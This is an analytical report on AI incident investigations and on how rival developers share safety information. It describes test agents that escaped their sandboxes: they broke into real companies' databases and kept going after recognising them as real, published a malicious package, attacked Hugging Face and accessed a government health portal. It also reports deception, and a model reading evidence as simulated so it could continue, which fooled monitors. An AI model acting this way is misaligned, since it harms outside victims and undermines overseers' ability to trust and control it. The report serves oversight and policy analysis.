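OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own tests. It began on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. At first it reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

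All three incidents happened in tests built by an outside company, Irregular, and stemmed from the mistaken internet connection described earlier. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target of the same name and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued after identifying the company as real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an unreleased model broke into a company's application but stopped after identifying its target as outside the exercise.

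In July, Anthropic thought these events were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, mainly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It revised that view in September, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what its models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model still usually went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

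METR couldn't do these experiments with OpenAI's main model. The results show how easily an explanation given in the first week can be wrong. An expert asked on 30 July why Mythos 5 had done this, who had seen only its written reasoning, could well have given Anthropic's first answer.

According to Anthropic's September account, some of its newer monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when tested on the old transcripts, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The METR team would have recognised the problem, which is that an AI system may simply accept another system's explanation.

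METR's involvement led to the discovery of a fourth incident before METR had examined anything. In August, while gathering transcripts for the investigators, Anthropic's staff found a set that their July search had missed. It contained an incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Preparing for the investigators seems to have exposed the omission, much as people often find mistakes in their accounts while preparing for an audit.

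Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. But in October Anthropic disclosed the stray visa applications, some of which dated from May. Either the September search didn't cover those transcripts, it missed the applications, or Anthropic considered them less serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could run a search on that scale. Hardly any outside group could either, so investigators will have to let developers do the searching and then check samples of what the search rejected.

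METR's agreement with Anthropic fixes some weaknesses in METR's terms at OpenAI. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the periods in which the incidents occurred, and employees may share confidential information with it.

### More access, more deletions

METR has also reviewed other aspects of Anthropic's work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR in October, assesses part of a safety report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, measures how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that this second assessment is separate from the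 investigation of the incidents.

| | OpenAI incident (August) | Anthropic safety report (October) | Anthropic research speed (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | A "relatively lightweight" review | 11 weeks |
| Material | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, nine interviews | Anthropic's internal report only | Extensive access, including information about unreleased models |
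| Developer's rights | Could remove non-public information | Could remove text or veto publication | Could remove non-public information |
| What it removed | Most direct quotations of reasoning, some figures, some details of training | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic formally had the most control over the October review and could have stopped it altogether, but it removed nothing. That review was also based on a single document. In November, METR saw far more of the company's confidential information, under much tighter limits on what it could publish about it. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

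Three reviews are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because an outsider who sees more will see more that a developer doesn't want its rivals to know. A public incident report will therefore always leave something out, so it matters more whether anyone independent gets the full version. METR's private report contained the extra quotations, for example, but it went to OpenAI, the company under investigation.

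### Findings from people without inside access

Some of the important evidence came from people who couldn't see the developers' records. Hugging Face detected the attack, cut off the agents and reconstructed much of what they had done before it knew who was responsible. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. The transcripts partly support him. One agent, for instance, chose not to touch machines it could have restarted or deleted. But the transcripts also contain plenty of deception that a victim would struggle to see.

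Outsiders can also find events that a developer has left out. According to The Next Web, researchers said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company hadn't disclosed. Using a site doesn't necessarily mean breaking into it, so this could range from harmless to serious. METR couldn't have followed this kind of lead in August, because its agreement excluded whether the agents had used the message board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face.

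Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic left the incident out of its September assessment but plans to study it. Testing institutes depend on developers for access to models, but they write their own tests and keep their own logs, so they can start reading transcripts the day something goes wrong without needing the developer's permission. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, which suggests that the behaviour isn't specific to OpenAI's training. Independent tests of several developers' models would be a good way to check.

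### How long the victims waited

An OpenAI agent gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September. Those 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to discover the incident, which reflects how well it monitors its agents, and the time it then took to report it, which reflects how willing it is to tell people. People have nonetheless treated the full 84 days as a measure of how long the company kept quiet.

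The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases can be divided in this way.

| Incident | Agent's action to developer's discovery | Discovery to first notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Nine days (11 to 20 July) | Same day |
| Anthropic's first three | About three months or more for the earliest (April to 24 July) | Three days |
| Anthropic's fourth | About seven months (January to August) | Some weeks at most |

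In these cases, nearly all the delay came before the developer knew. The Medicare case looks different, but how different depends on when OpenAI discovered the access. If OpenAI discovered it during the investigation that began on 20 July, at least 32 of the 84 days passed before it knew and at most 52 afterwards. Fifty-two days would be a long time to wait before telling a government. If OpenAI discovered it only in September, it may have told Australia promptly, but its investigators would have taken weeks to find a break-in at a government service.

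METR's team would not have found the access, because it happened eight days before the start of the period OpenAI had set for the investigation.

It is also hard to say when a company knows about an incident. One team at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access in May, and on-call staff knew about the message board in June, but the company dates its discovery to 20 July. The Next Web points out that a company's duty to report an incident begins only when it becomes aware of it, and that finding out can be very expensive. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will have more to report than one that doesn't look. Anthropic's seven-month delay looks bad partly because the company went back and found the incident.

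On 16 September, six days after it notified Australia, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents. In its August report, it had promised clearer rules about which behaviour staff must escalate and who decides whether to notify the people affected. Critics object that the framework is internal and voluntary. OpenAI judges whether an event qualifies, and it can change the rules or depart from them without breaking any law.

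Written rules are still better than none, because people can compare them with what the company does. OpenAI has also asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, so it isn't relying on voluntary promises alone. But the main weakness, as the critics have pointed out, is that if OpenAI wrongly decides an event doesn't qualify, nobody outside will know there was anything to dispute. A modest remedy would be to let an outside investigator read the list of events OpenAI decided not to disclose, with its reasons.

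### Investigating afterwards and advising at the time

By the time METR's team arrived on 29 July, OpenAI had stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and shut down nearly all copies of the models involved. The investigators could explain those events but not influence them. They produced a first report after two days, a second a week later and a final one in late August. This allowed them to correct themselves, and each report was better than the last.

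An advisory group would have had to give its advice at the first of those stages. METR's first visit is therefore a good guide to what experts could say after 48 hours, even with willing hosts and a great deal of computing power. They would have known which models took part and roughly what had happened, but they would have had only some of the transcripts and would have misunderstood the name of the main organiser. Officials could still have acted on that advice if the experts had made clear how little of the record they had seen.

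Outside advice would probably have been most useful on 27 June. OpenAI's staff had linked the scanning to the test and found the message board, and somebody had to decide whether the test should continue. A duty expert with no deadline to meet could have asked whether anyone at the company had seen agents communicate like this before, and someone had, in May. The expert might not have thought to ask, and the answer might not have changed the decision, but stopping one test for a day would have done OpenAI little harm.

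The later investigation better explained why the agents acted as they did, and it let investigators challenge the developer's account within the agreed questions. But OpenAI helped others fastest simply by saying publicly that its models had escaped from a test. Anthropic started its search two days after that statement and found three incidents within another day, without needing to know why OpenAI's agents had escaped. Experts advising during an incident should therefore ask early whether other developers need a warning, and leave the agents' motives until there is time to investigate them properly.

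OpenAI and the investigators did not settle their terms until 29 July, after the main model had been locked away. The advance agreement suggested earlier for saving a copy of the model could also give investigators access on the first day and let them choose which dates to examine.

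## Why competing developers withhold information

In its July 2026 announcement, OpenAI warned its rivals without revealing how it had trained its models. Most safety information is harder to share without revealing a company's secrets.

Experts generally want developers to share more information. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society which ways of improving AI security mattered most. Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, the company that built the tests in Anthropic's incidents, but the paper doesn't list sharing among the recommendations likely to help Irregular's business.

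Developers still withhold a lot of information. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, collects accounts from their staff. One former OpenAI employee wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, while a researcher there said that most of its work on extreme risks is published. The post also cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. It gives innocent explanations too, such as the time it takes to write up research and the risk that some results would help attackers.

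### What a warning costs the sender

The most direct evidence about motives comes from self-driving cars. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people who worked with driving data, each at a different organisation. All of them saw benefits in sharing records of crashes and near-crashes, but their companies rarely did so. One thought it absurd that so many test cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, so the study can't show how common each motive is, but it explains well how these motives lead companies to withhold data.

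A company that shares what it learns about a safety problem may lose its technical lead, because its rivals can skip the work of identifying the problem. Several interviewees said that this work could take longer than solving the problem. One company employed 600 to 700 people just to label data. An AI developer might spend three months working out why its agents cheat, and then could explain the cause to a rival in one sentence. The rival would get a safer model, and probably a more useful one, since customers don't want agents that fake their results.

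Safety records can also expose how a company builds its product. An interviewee told Sandhaus and colleagues that driving data could reveal the design of a car's sensors, and another said that much of his company's data came from prototypes it had never released. An AI agent's transcripts similarly show its instructions, its tools and how well an unreleased model reasons. A rival could train its own model on the transcripts to copy some of the agent's abilities.

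Reporting an incident can also harm a company's reputation. A firm that has suffered an attack may keep quiet because it worries about its sales or share price, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*. The first developer to report a fault also takes the blame for it, though its rivals' systems may have the same fault. Developers with good monitoring face more of this harm because they find more incidents to report.

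A warning creates legal risk for both companies. It could become evidence against the sender, and the recipient can't plead ignorance if its own agent later does the same thing, so lawyers on both sides may prefer silence. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may even deter some developers from testing rigorously. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of competition law can also discourage sharing, even when that fear is unfounded.

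Contracts can also make sharing harder. An office agent's log may contain a hospital's appointments or a freight company's bookings, and the developer may need the customer's permission to show it to anyone. Partners can object even if no contract forbids sharing. Some of the self-driving companies withheld data because partners such as car manufacturers advised them to keep it, at least until they knew what it was worth.

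Privacy is one of the weaker reasons companies give for withholding information. The interviewees thought it was manageable, since most of them already blurred the faces of people in the street, and the researchers suspect that companies sometimes use privacy as an excuse.

### What trade-secret law protects

American federal law and a European Union directive, both from 2016, protect trade secrets on similar terms. Knowledge of a failure can be a trade secret. According to the official comments on the model law behind most American states' rules, expensive research showing that a process doesn't work can qualify. Knowledge of a training flaw could therefore be a trade secret, at least if the flaw was hard to find.

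A developer that shares a trade secret usually loses legal protection for it unless the recipient has a duty to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, could claim compensation for the disclosure of safety data it had given the government while the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data it had submitted without that guarantee. A developer's lawyers will want a confidentiality agreement in writing before an engineer calls an advisory group or a rival, which is another reason to settle terms before any incident.

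Even a signed confidentiality agreement does not fully protect the information a developer shares. Some American courts have found that protection ended when the agreement expired. The law also allows independent discovery. If a rival learns from a warning only where to look, then finds the same flaw in its own model and invents a better repair, the sender will struggle to prove that the rival misused anything.

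A developer that receives a warning from a rival may already be working on the same repair and have to prove years later that it didn't copy the idea. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million to settle a claim over self-driving car secrets that a former Waymo engineer had allegedly taken. That case didn't involve a warning, but it helps explain why a company's lawyers might not want its engineers to open a rival's technical report.

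None of this stops a company from disclosing its own secrets, but individual employees have less freedom. American federal law protects an employee who confidentially tells an official or a lawyer about suspected lawbreaking. It does not protect an employee who warns someone at a rival company about a fault that might also hurt somebody there.

### Sorting information by value and cost

Some kinds of information improve rivals' safety far more than others, and the most useful kinds aren't always the ones a developer loses most by sharing. The ratings below are rough judgements.

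| Item | Value to rivals' safety | Commercial cost to the sender |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) | High, because the same prompt often works on several models | Low, especially once the sender has fixed it |
| An attacker's identity | High, because an attacker who loses one account can move to another company's model | Low to moderate, because the records may include customers' data and the accusation may be wrong |
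| A training flaw | High if rivals train their models in similar ways | High, because explaining the flaw may reveal the method |
| An evaluation result | Moderate, but higher if the test comes with it | Moderate, because it may reveal what an unreleased model can do |
| Model internals (weights, design, training data) | Low for most purposes, because rivals have to repair their own models | Very high |

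Kolt and colleagues divide information in much the same way. Under their proposal, developers would give details of training data, model design and forthcoming training runs only to governments. Rivals that also contribute would receive descriptions of incidents, safety test results and information about safeguards. This division is sensible because a company rarely needs a competitor's weights to fix its own model, although part of the team worked at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in keeping its methods from rivals.

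The categories overlap, and this matters most for training flaws. It helps to separate what the agent did, what triggered it and how training produced the behaviour. Once rivals knew that impossible tasks had helped to trigger the attack on Hugging Face, they could look for such tasks in their own tests the same afternoon, without knowing about OpenAI's training methods. A full explanation of the cause would be more valuable, but it could go to a smaller group first.

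### A repeated game

The following game uses invented numbers for illustration. In every round, two developers each learn something the other needs to know. A developer gains b = 10 by receiving a warning and loses c = 4 by sending one. The table shows one developer's payoff.

| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer shares | 6 | −4 |
| Developer withholds | 10 | 0 |

If they play only once, each does better by withholding, whatever the other does, and both end up with 0 instead of 6.

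If the game repeats, a developer that withholds information may lose its rival's future warnings. Suppose the rival always notices and sharing then ends for good. The developer that withholds saves 4 now but forgoes 6 in every later round. Let w be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the current one. The lost rounds are then worth 6w/(1 − w), which is at least 4 when w is at least c/b, or 0.40.

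In practice, a rival often wouldn't notice withheld information, because a developer can keep quiet about an incident that nobody else saw. If the rival notices with probability p in each round, the threshold rises to c/(c + p(b − c)). At p = 0.25 this is 4/(4 + 1.5), or about 0.73. If w is only the chance that the relationship survives to another round, sharing fails once that chance drops below about 73%. A developer that expects to pull permanently ahead next year, or to go bankrupt, has little reason to keep sharing.

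The threshold rises with the amount a developer loses by sharing an item. With p still at 0.25, the threshold is about 0.31 for a jailbreak with a loss of 1 and about 0.94 for a training flaw with a loss of 8, so the same two companies could exchange jailbreaks for years without ever mentioning a training flaw.

The model leaves out much of what makes sharing difficult. There are more than two frontier developers, and a company that gets few useful warnings has less to lose by withholding its own. Developers can also share a vague version of a warning, which is harder to punish than silence. A developer may also be silent because it doesn't yet know about an incident. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own, and a rival that treated those months as cheating would have ended a useful exchange by mistake. Real companies would probably forgive a lapse or renegotiate. The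 payoffs also exclude the harm an agent might do to other people, so an exchange that suits both developers may still involve too little sharing for everyone else.

### Two models of security sharing

Economists studied this problem in the early 2000s, after the US government encouraged companies to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), where firms in the same sector warn each other of threats. Two theoretical papers reach quite different conclusions.

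Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each decide how much to spend on protecting their data. When the firms share information, part of each firm's spending also protects the other. If both have to share, each spends less because it benefits from the other's spending. Security may improve or get worse, depending on how well the other firm's spending can replace its own. Both firms are still better off, since any given level of security costs them less. But neither will keep an agreement to share without some further incentive, because each would rather receive the other's information and withhold its own, as in a single round of the game above.

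An AI developer that expects warnings from its rivals may run fewer tests of its own. It could then miss any failures that only its own models have.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, add customers and prices. Two firms sell similar products. They first choose how much to spend on security (t) and what share of their security information to disclose (s, between 0 and 1), and then they set prices. In slightly simplified notation, these choices change the demand for firm 1's product by

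t₁ − k·t₂ + d·t₂·s₂ − g(s₁, s₂).

Here k measures how many customers firm 1 loses when its rival becomes more secure, d measures how much firm 1 gains from what its rival discloses, and g is the cost of leaks, which rises as firm 1 discloses more.

When firm 1 shares information, it makes its rival's product more attractive, so the rival charges more. Firm 1 can then raise its own price without losing as many customers. This effect is stronger when the two products are more similar, so closer rivals share more, provided that k is small. Sharing and security spending also rise together, whereas Gordon and colleagues found that sharing firms spend less. Firms never share everything, because leaks become too expensive. They share nothing if d is negative, meaning that disclosures reduce the other firm's sales.

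Gordon and colleagues assume that a firm's losses and profits don't depend on whether its rival suffers a breach, so their analysis can't show how closer rivalry affects sharing. They made this assumption to study other obstacles to sharing. But they note that if a firm gains when its rival suffers a breach, this alone gives it a reason not to share information.

Whether Gal-Or and Ghose's model applies to AI depends largely on what a rival does with the help it gets. It might raise its prices, as in their model, or it might release its next product a month earlier, which would hurt the sender. Frontier developers compete heavily on capability, so the second response seems at least as likely. The twelve people Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed blamed fierce competition for their companies' secrecy, and one stressed the advantage of being first to market. Their opinions don't refute the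 model, but they suggest that it misses something in industries where companies race to release new products. Closer rivalry probably makes warnings about common attackers more valuable, because customers gain confidence in every provider, but it probably makes warnings about training flaws less valuable.

### How secrecy distorts expert advice

Experts who advise on an incident often get their evidence from a company that is trying to keep it from competitors. This can make their advice worse even if everyone involved is honest.

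The most obvious problem is that developers select the evidence they share. Suppose a developer gives an advisory group every transcript in which its monitor raised an alarm. The monitor caught every dangerous action in those transcripts, so the experts may conclude that it works well. But they never received the transcripts in which it missed a dangerous action. The developer might not have meant to mislead anyone, since looking for alarms is a natural way to search millions of records.

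Confidentiality terms can stop experts from reporting a problem that they see at more than one developer. An expert might examine incidents at two developers and notice that both trained their agents with the same kind of reward. Because she has promised each company not to discuss its methods with anyone else, she can tell each one about its own fault, but she can't tell either of them, or the officials, that the fault is probably common to the industry.

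Sometimes experts know the cause but can't name it in public. In the freight case, they might establish that training had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by any available means. If the developer regards its reward system as a trade secret, the public advice may refer only to "factors in training". That is too vague for a rival to test for the same problem, or for a hospital to judge whether the developer's repair is adequate. The experts may also drop a good recommendation because they can't explain it in public, and nobody outside the group will know they considered it.

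Experts who need the developer's permission to investigate again may also soften their criticism, a pressure METR's team admitted to. Researchers who rely on a developer for access to unreleased models face the same pressure. A record of advice should state these limits, because readers will give much less weight to a finding of "no sign of a wider fault" if they know that the terms excluded looking for one.

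### Remedies and what they cost

A neutral custodian could hold evidence from several developers, compare it and send out warnings without sharing the underlying records. This would solve the problem of the expert with two confidentiality agreements. But it would also put several companies' secrets in one place, making the custodian a target for theft. Custodians can also lose the companies' trust. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in January 2003 the security firm Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws. The firm claimed that CERT had passed its reports to third parties, including potential competitors. A custodian therefore needs good security, funding for staff and strict rules on use, such as those the Frontier Model Forum applies to its members.

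Universities could do part of this work. Several of the self-driving interviewees said they would be more willing to share with academics, because it would help their company's reputation with less risk of exposure to competitors. Sandhaus and colleagues want the academics to refuse any agreement that doesn't let them publish adequate data. That protects the academics' independence, but the companies with the most worrying records may then go elsewhere.

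On-site inspection keeps the records on the developer's computers. Experts can read far more than the company would send them, and rivals get nothing. But inspection is slow and takes up the time of experts, who are already scarce. Other experts can't easily check the findings, because the evidence stays with the developer. The developer also controls the search tools, so inspectors would still need the random checks described earlier.

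Anonymised summaries are cheaper and can reach many more people. Kolt and colleagues recommend them for rivals and outside experts, while governments would get the company's name. They warn that readers may identify the developer from the tests described in a summary. The small number of companies makes this easier. In a scheme with six developers, each recipient can rule itself out, which leaves only five possible sources. Removing enough detail to hide the company may also remove the detail that engineers need. Anonymity also makes it awkward to ask the sender a question, and it can hide a developer that keeps making the same mistake.

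A developer could instead send rivals a test. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that car companies put dangerous road scenarios into a shared simulator, so that everyone can practise on them without seeing anyone's software. After the visa applications, Anthropic could have given other developers a practice form that fails to load, with a harmless copy of the real website within the agents' reach, so that each company could see what its own agents did. For many agent failures, sharing a test still seems the best option, though somebody has to build it and keep it out of training data, because a model that has practised on it may pass without being safe.

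Another possibility is to change the incentives directly. Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies from legal liability for taking part in the reporting scheme, and suggest that developers pay a deposit that they get back by participating in good faith. A safe harbour reduces the legal risk of sending a warning, but one that is too broad could leave injured people without a remedy. Developers would lose their deposit for withholding information only if somebody could detect it. Random checks of incident records would make detection more likely, and in the game above, raising the chance of detection from 25% to 50% would lower the threshold from 0.73 to about 0.57.

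### Does one firm's disaster harm all?

Developers arguably have less reason to withhold information than these points suggest. Serious AI failures are rare, so a company can't easily prove that its model is safer than one that just caused a disaster. After a disaster, customers may avoid every provider, and new rules would apply to them all. A developer that helps a rival avoid a disaster therefore protects its own business too.

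In the game, if warning a rival spares the sender an expected loss of 2, the net loss from sharing falls from 4 to 2, and the threshold at p = 0.25 drops from 0.73 to 0.50. If it spares the sender 4 or more, sharing is worthwhile even in a single round. Developers have also cooperated in practice. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in a pilot exercise, and both have published research on how models can deceive their developers.

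Competing developers have the most reason to share information that could prevent a disaster, because a disaster would hurt all of them, but most incidents are smaller. If a rival's agent loses a customer's files, that customer may switch to another provider. A developer that finds a modest fault has to guess whether it will eventually cause a disaster or only embarrass one competitor. Developers also have a reason to withhold safety improvements that are easy to demonstrate. A company that has worked out how to stop its agents from faking results can show this to a customer in an afternoon, and it could lose that advantage by sharing the method.

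The free-rider problem applies even to disasters. If preventing one is worth 12 to six developers together, each gains 2, but the company that sends the warning bears the whole cost of 4, so it would rather another company sent it.

The self-driving interviews are also evidence against the optimistic view. A bad crash can damage public trust in all self-driving cars, yet the companies did not share their data. Shared danger is probably enough to make developers exchange jailbreaks and attackers' identities, because they lose little by sharing them. It is much less likely to make them disclose a training flaw that took months to find, so a custodian, a shared test or a legal duty would add the most there.

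## The channels through which developers share information

Developers lose little by sharing a jailbreak, and some have had a formal channel for doing so since March 2025, when the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement. Developers also share information with each other directly, and governments have begun to demand some of the same information.

### One warning under the Forum's agreement

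A researcher who finds a prompt that makes her company's model write working malware may suspect that it also works on rivals' models. The Frontier Model Forum sometimes helped in such cases even before its information-sharing agreement. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum notified researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse.

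The agreement allows her company to send the warning only if it is a member, and only other members will receive it. A university team that found the same prompt would have to contact each developer directly or persuade a member to pass it on.

The warning must also fit one of three categories:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it
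- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously, that could cause large-scale harm

The malware prompt is plainly a vulnerability. Anthropic's stray visa applications are a harder case, but they seem to fit too, since Anthropic could have described them as a flaw in how the model was meant to work or as evidence about autonomy. The wording seems broad enough to cover even a training flaw, so if members don't exchange information about those, it is probably because sharing it would harm the sender. A chatbot that worsens one teenager's distress fits less well, because the Forum wants the channel to concentrate on large-scale risks.

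A member that receives the prompt may use it only for the nine safety or security purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 paper. The member can test its own models with the prompt, strengthen their defences, search its systems for the same weakness and improve its monitoring. It can also prepare its incident responders for this kind of attack, or use the prompt to generate artificial training data that closes a known safety gap. It may not use the prompt to advertise a rival's weakness or to make a model better at ordinary coding.

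That boundary would be hard to enforce when a warning helps make a model both safer and more useful, because nobody outside the company could tell which purpose its engineers had in mind.

Experts and lawyers from the member companies spent about a year working out the scope and the legal protections. The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It hasn't explained how, so outsiders don't know, for example, whether a lawyer reads each message first or whether the sender can stay anonymous.

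### What the Forum says it has achieved

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security vulnerabilities. The Forum had also used the shared material to write guidance and build test datasets on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions in fields such as biology and cybersecurity that both researchers and attackers might ask. In May, the Forum said that sharing had produced "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

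These claims are plausible, but outsiders can't check them. The Forum hasn't published the agreement, the number of warnings, or an example of a fault that one member fixed because another reported it. It also hasn't said what happens to a member that misuses a warning or never sends one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear".

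Events in the summer of 2026 give some reason for doubt. OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board by 27 June. Other developers could have looked for the same behaviour, but nothing public shows that OpenAI told them through the Forum, and Anthropic began its search only after the public announcement in July. OpenAI may not have recognised the importance of what it had seen, in which case no channel would have helped. But a channel for early warnings is most valuable when members use it to share odd, half-understood observations like this one.

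The agreement also leaves out several important developers, including xAI, Mistral, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares information about incidents or model failures with others in the industry. The Forum said in February that it planned to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies.

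### Sharing information about copied models

The best-documented use of the channel concerns a threat to the developers' own business. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about Chinese companies that copied their models through "distillation", which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but the American companies forbid competitors to do it with theirs. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the version of the report published by Hindustan Times. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

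In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests. The agencies say the companies spread these requests across many providers and middlemen so that no single one would notice. Each developer therefore sees only part of a campaign, but several developers who compare suspicious accounts may recognise it.

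Copying is partly a safety problem, because a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But the companies sharing information are also the ones being copied, and US officials estimated that copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The case shows that rivals can cooperate against a common opponent, but it is weak evidence that they would tell each other about an embarrassing fault in their own models. Even in this case, uncertainty about competition law limited what the companies shared, according to people familiar with the effort.

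### Direct exchanges between developers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed so they wouldn't interfere with the tests. Both companies published their results that August.

Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own to help simulated users with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's models answered more often but gave more wrong answers.

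A big advantage of cross-testing over written warnings is that the tested company doesn't have to explain how it trained the model. The tester also thinks differently about what might go wrong, since a company tends to write tests for the faults it already expects. In the exercise, however, both sides chose which tests to run and what to publish, and the models had already been on sale for weeks or months. Cross-testing would be more useful before release, when a developer can still fix a fault quietly, but that is also when the developer least wants a rival to see the model.

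At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. Either company could end this arrangement at any time.

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, NDTV Profit reported. The three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight.

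Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are pushing to set up a safety body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would set norms for how developers report safety and security incidents, support outside testing before release and accredit auditors, according to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Common norms could provide a much-needed way to compare developers' reports. The brokers' regulator can fine or expel its members, and a government commission supervises it. Without similar powers and oversight, SAFA would depend on its founders' continued goodwill.

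Membership would also be a problem. Meta seems unlikely to be in the first group of companies assessed, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Some people in the industry fear that SAFA would keep smaller competitors out.

The reported candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR. She would be well qualified, but METR investigates incidents at the companies that would set up SAFA, so her appointment would require a strict recusal rule. The organisers had reportedly not yet approached everyone on the list.

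### How an ISAC passes on a warning

Cybersecurity's information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) are a much older channel between competitors. The US government began promoting these sector-wide warning centres in 1998, and the banks set up theirs in 1999.

When a bank notices someone trying stolen passwords from an internet address, it can send the address and a short description to its information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). Analysts there check whether other members have seen the same thing, remove the bank's name if it asks, and send out an alert. Another bank can then block the address within minutes. Members usually pay a fee. They also meet, run exercises and talk informally.

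Sharing threat information works well among banks partly because the useful information can be as small as an internet address, which reveals almost nothing about how a bank makes money. Every bank also wants the same criminals stopped. A faulty AI agent is harder to describe. Engineers who receive a warning may need to know the task, the tools and the instructions to reproduce the behaviour, and those details reveal much more about the sender's product.

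Senders also need to control how widely a warning spreads. Most of the security industry does this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Label | Who may read the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it, such as the people on a call |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
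| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

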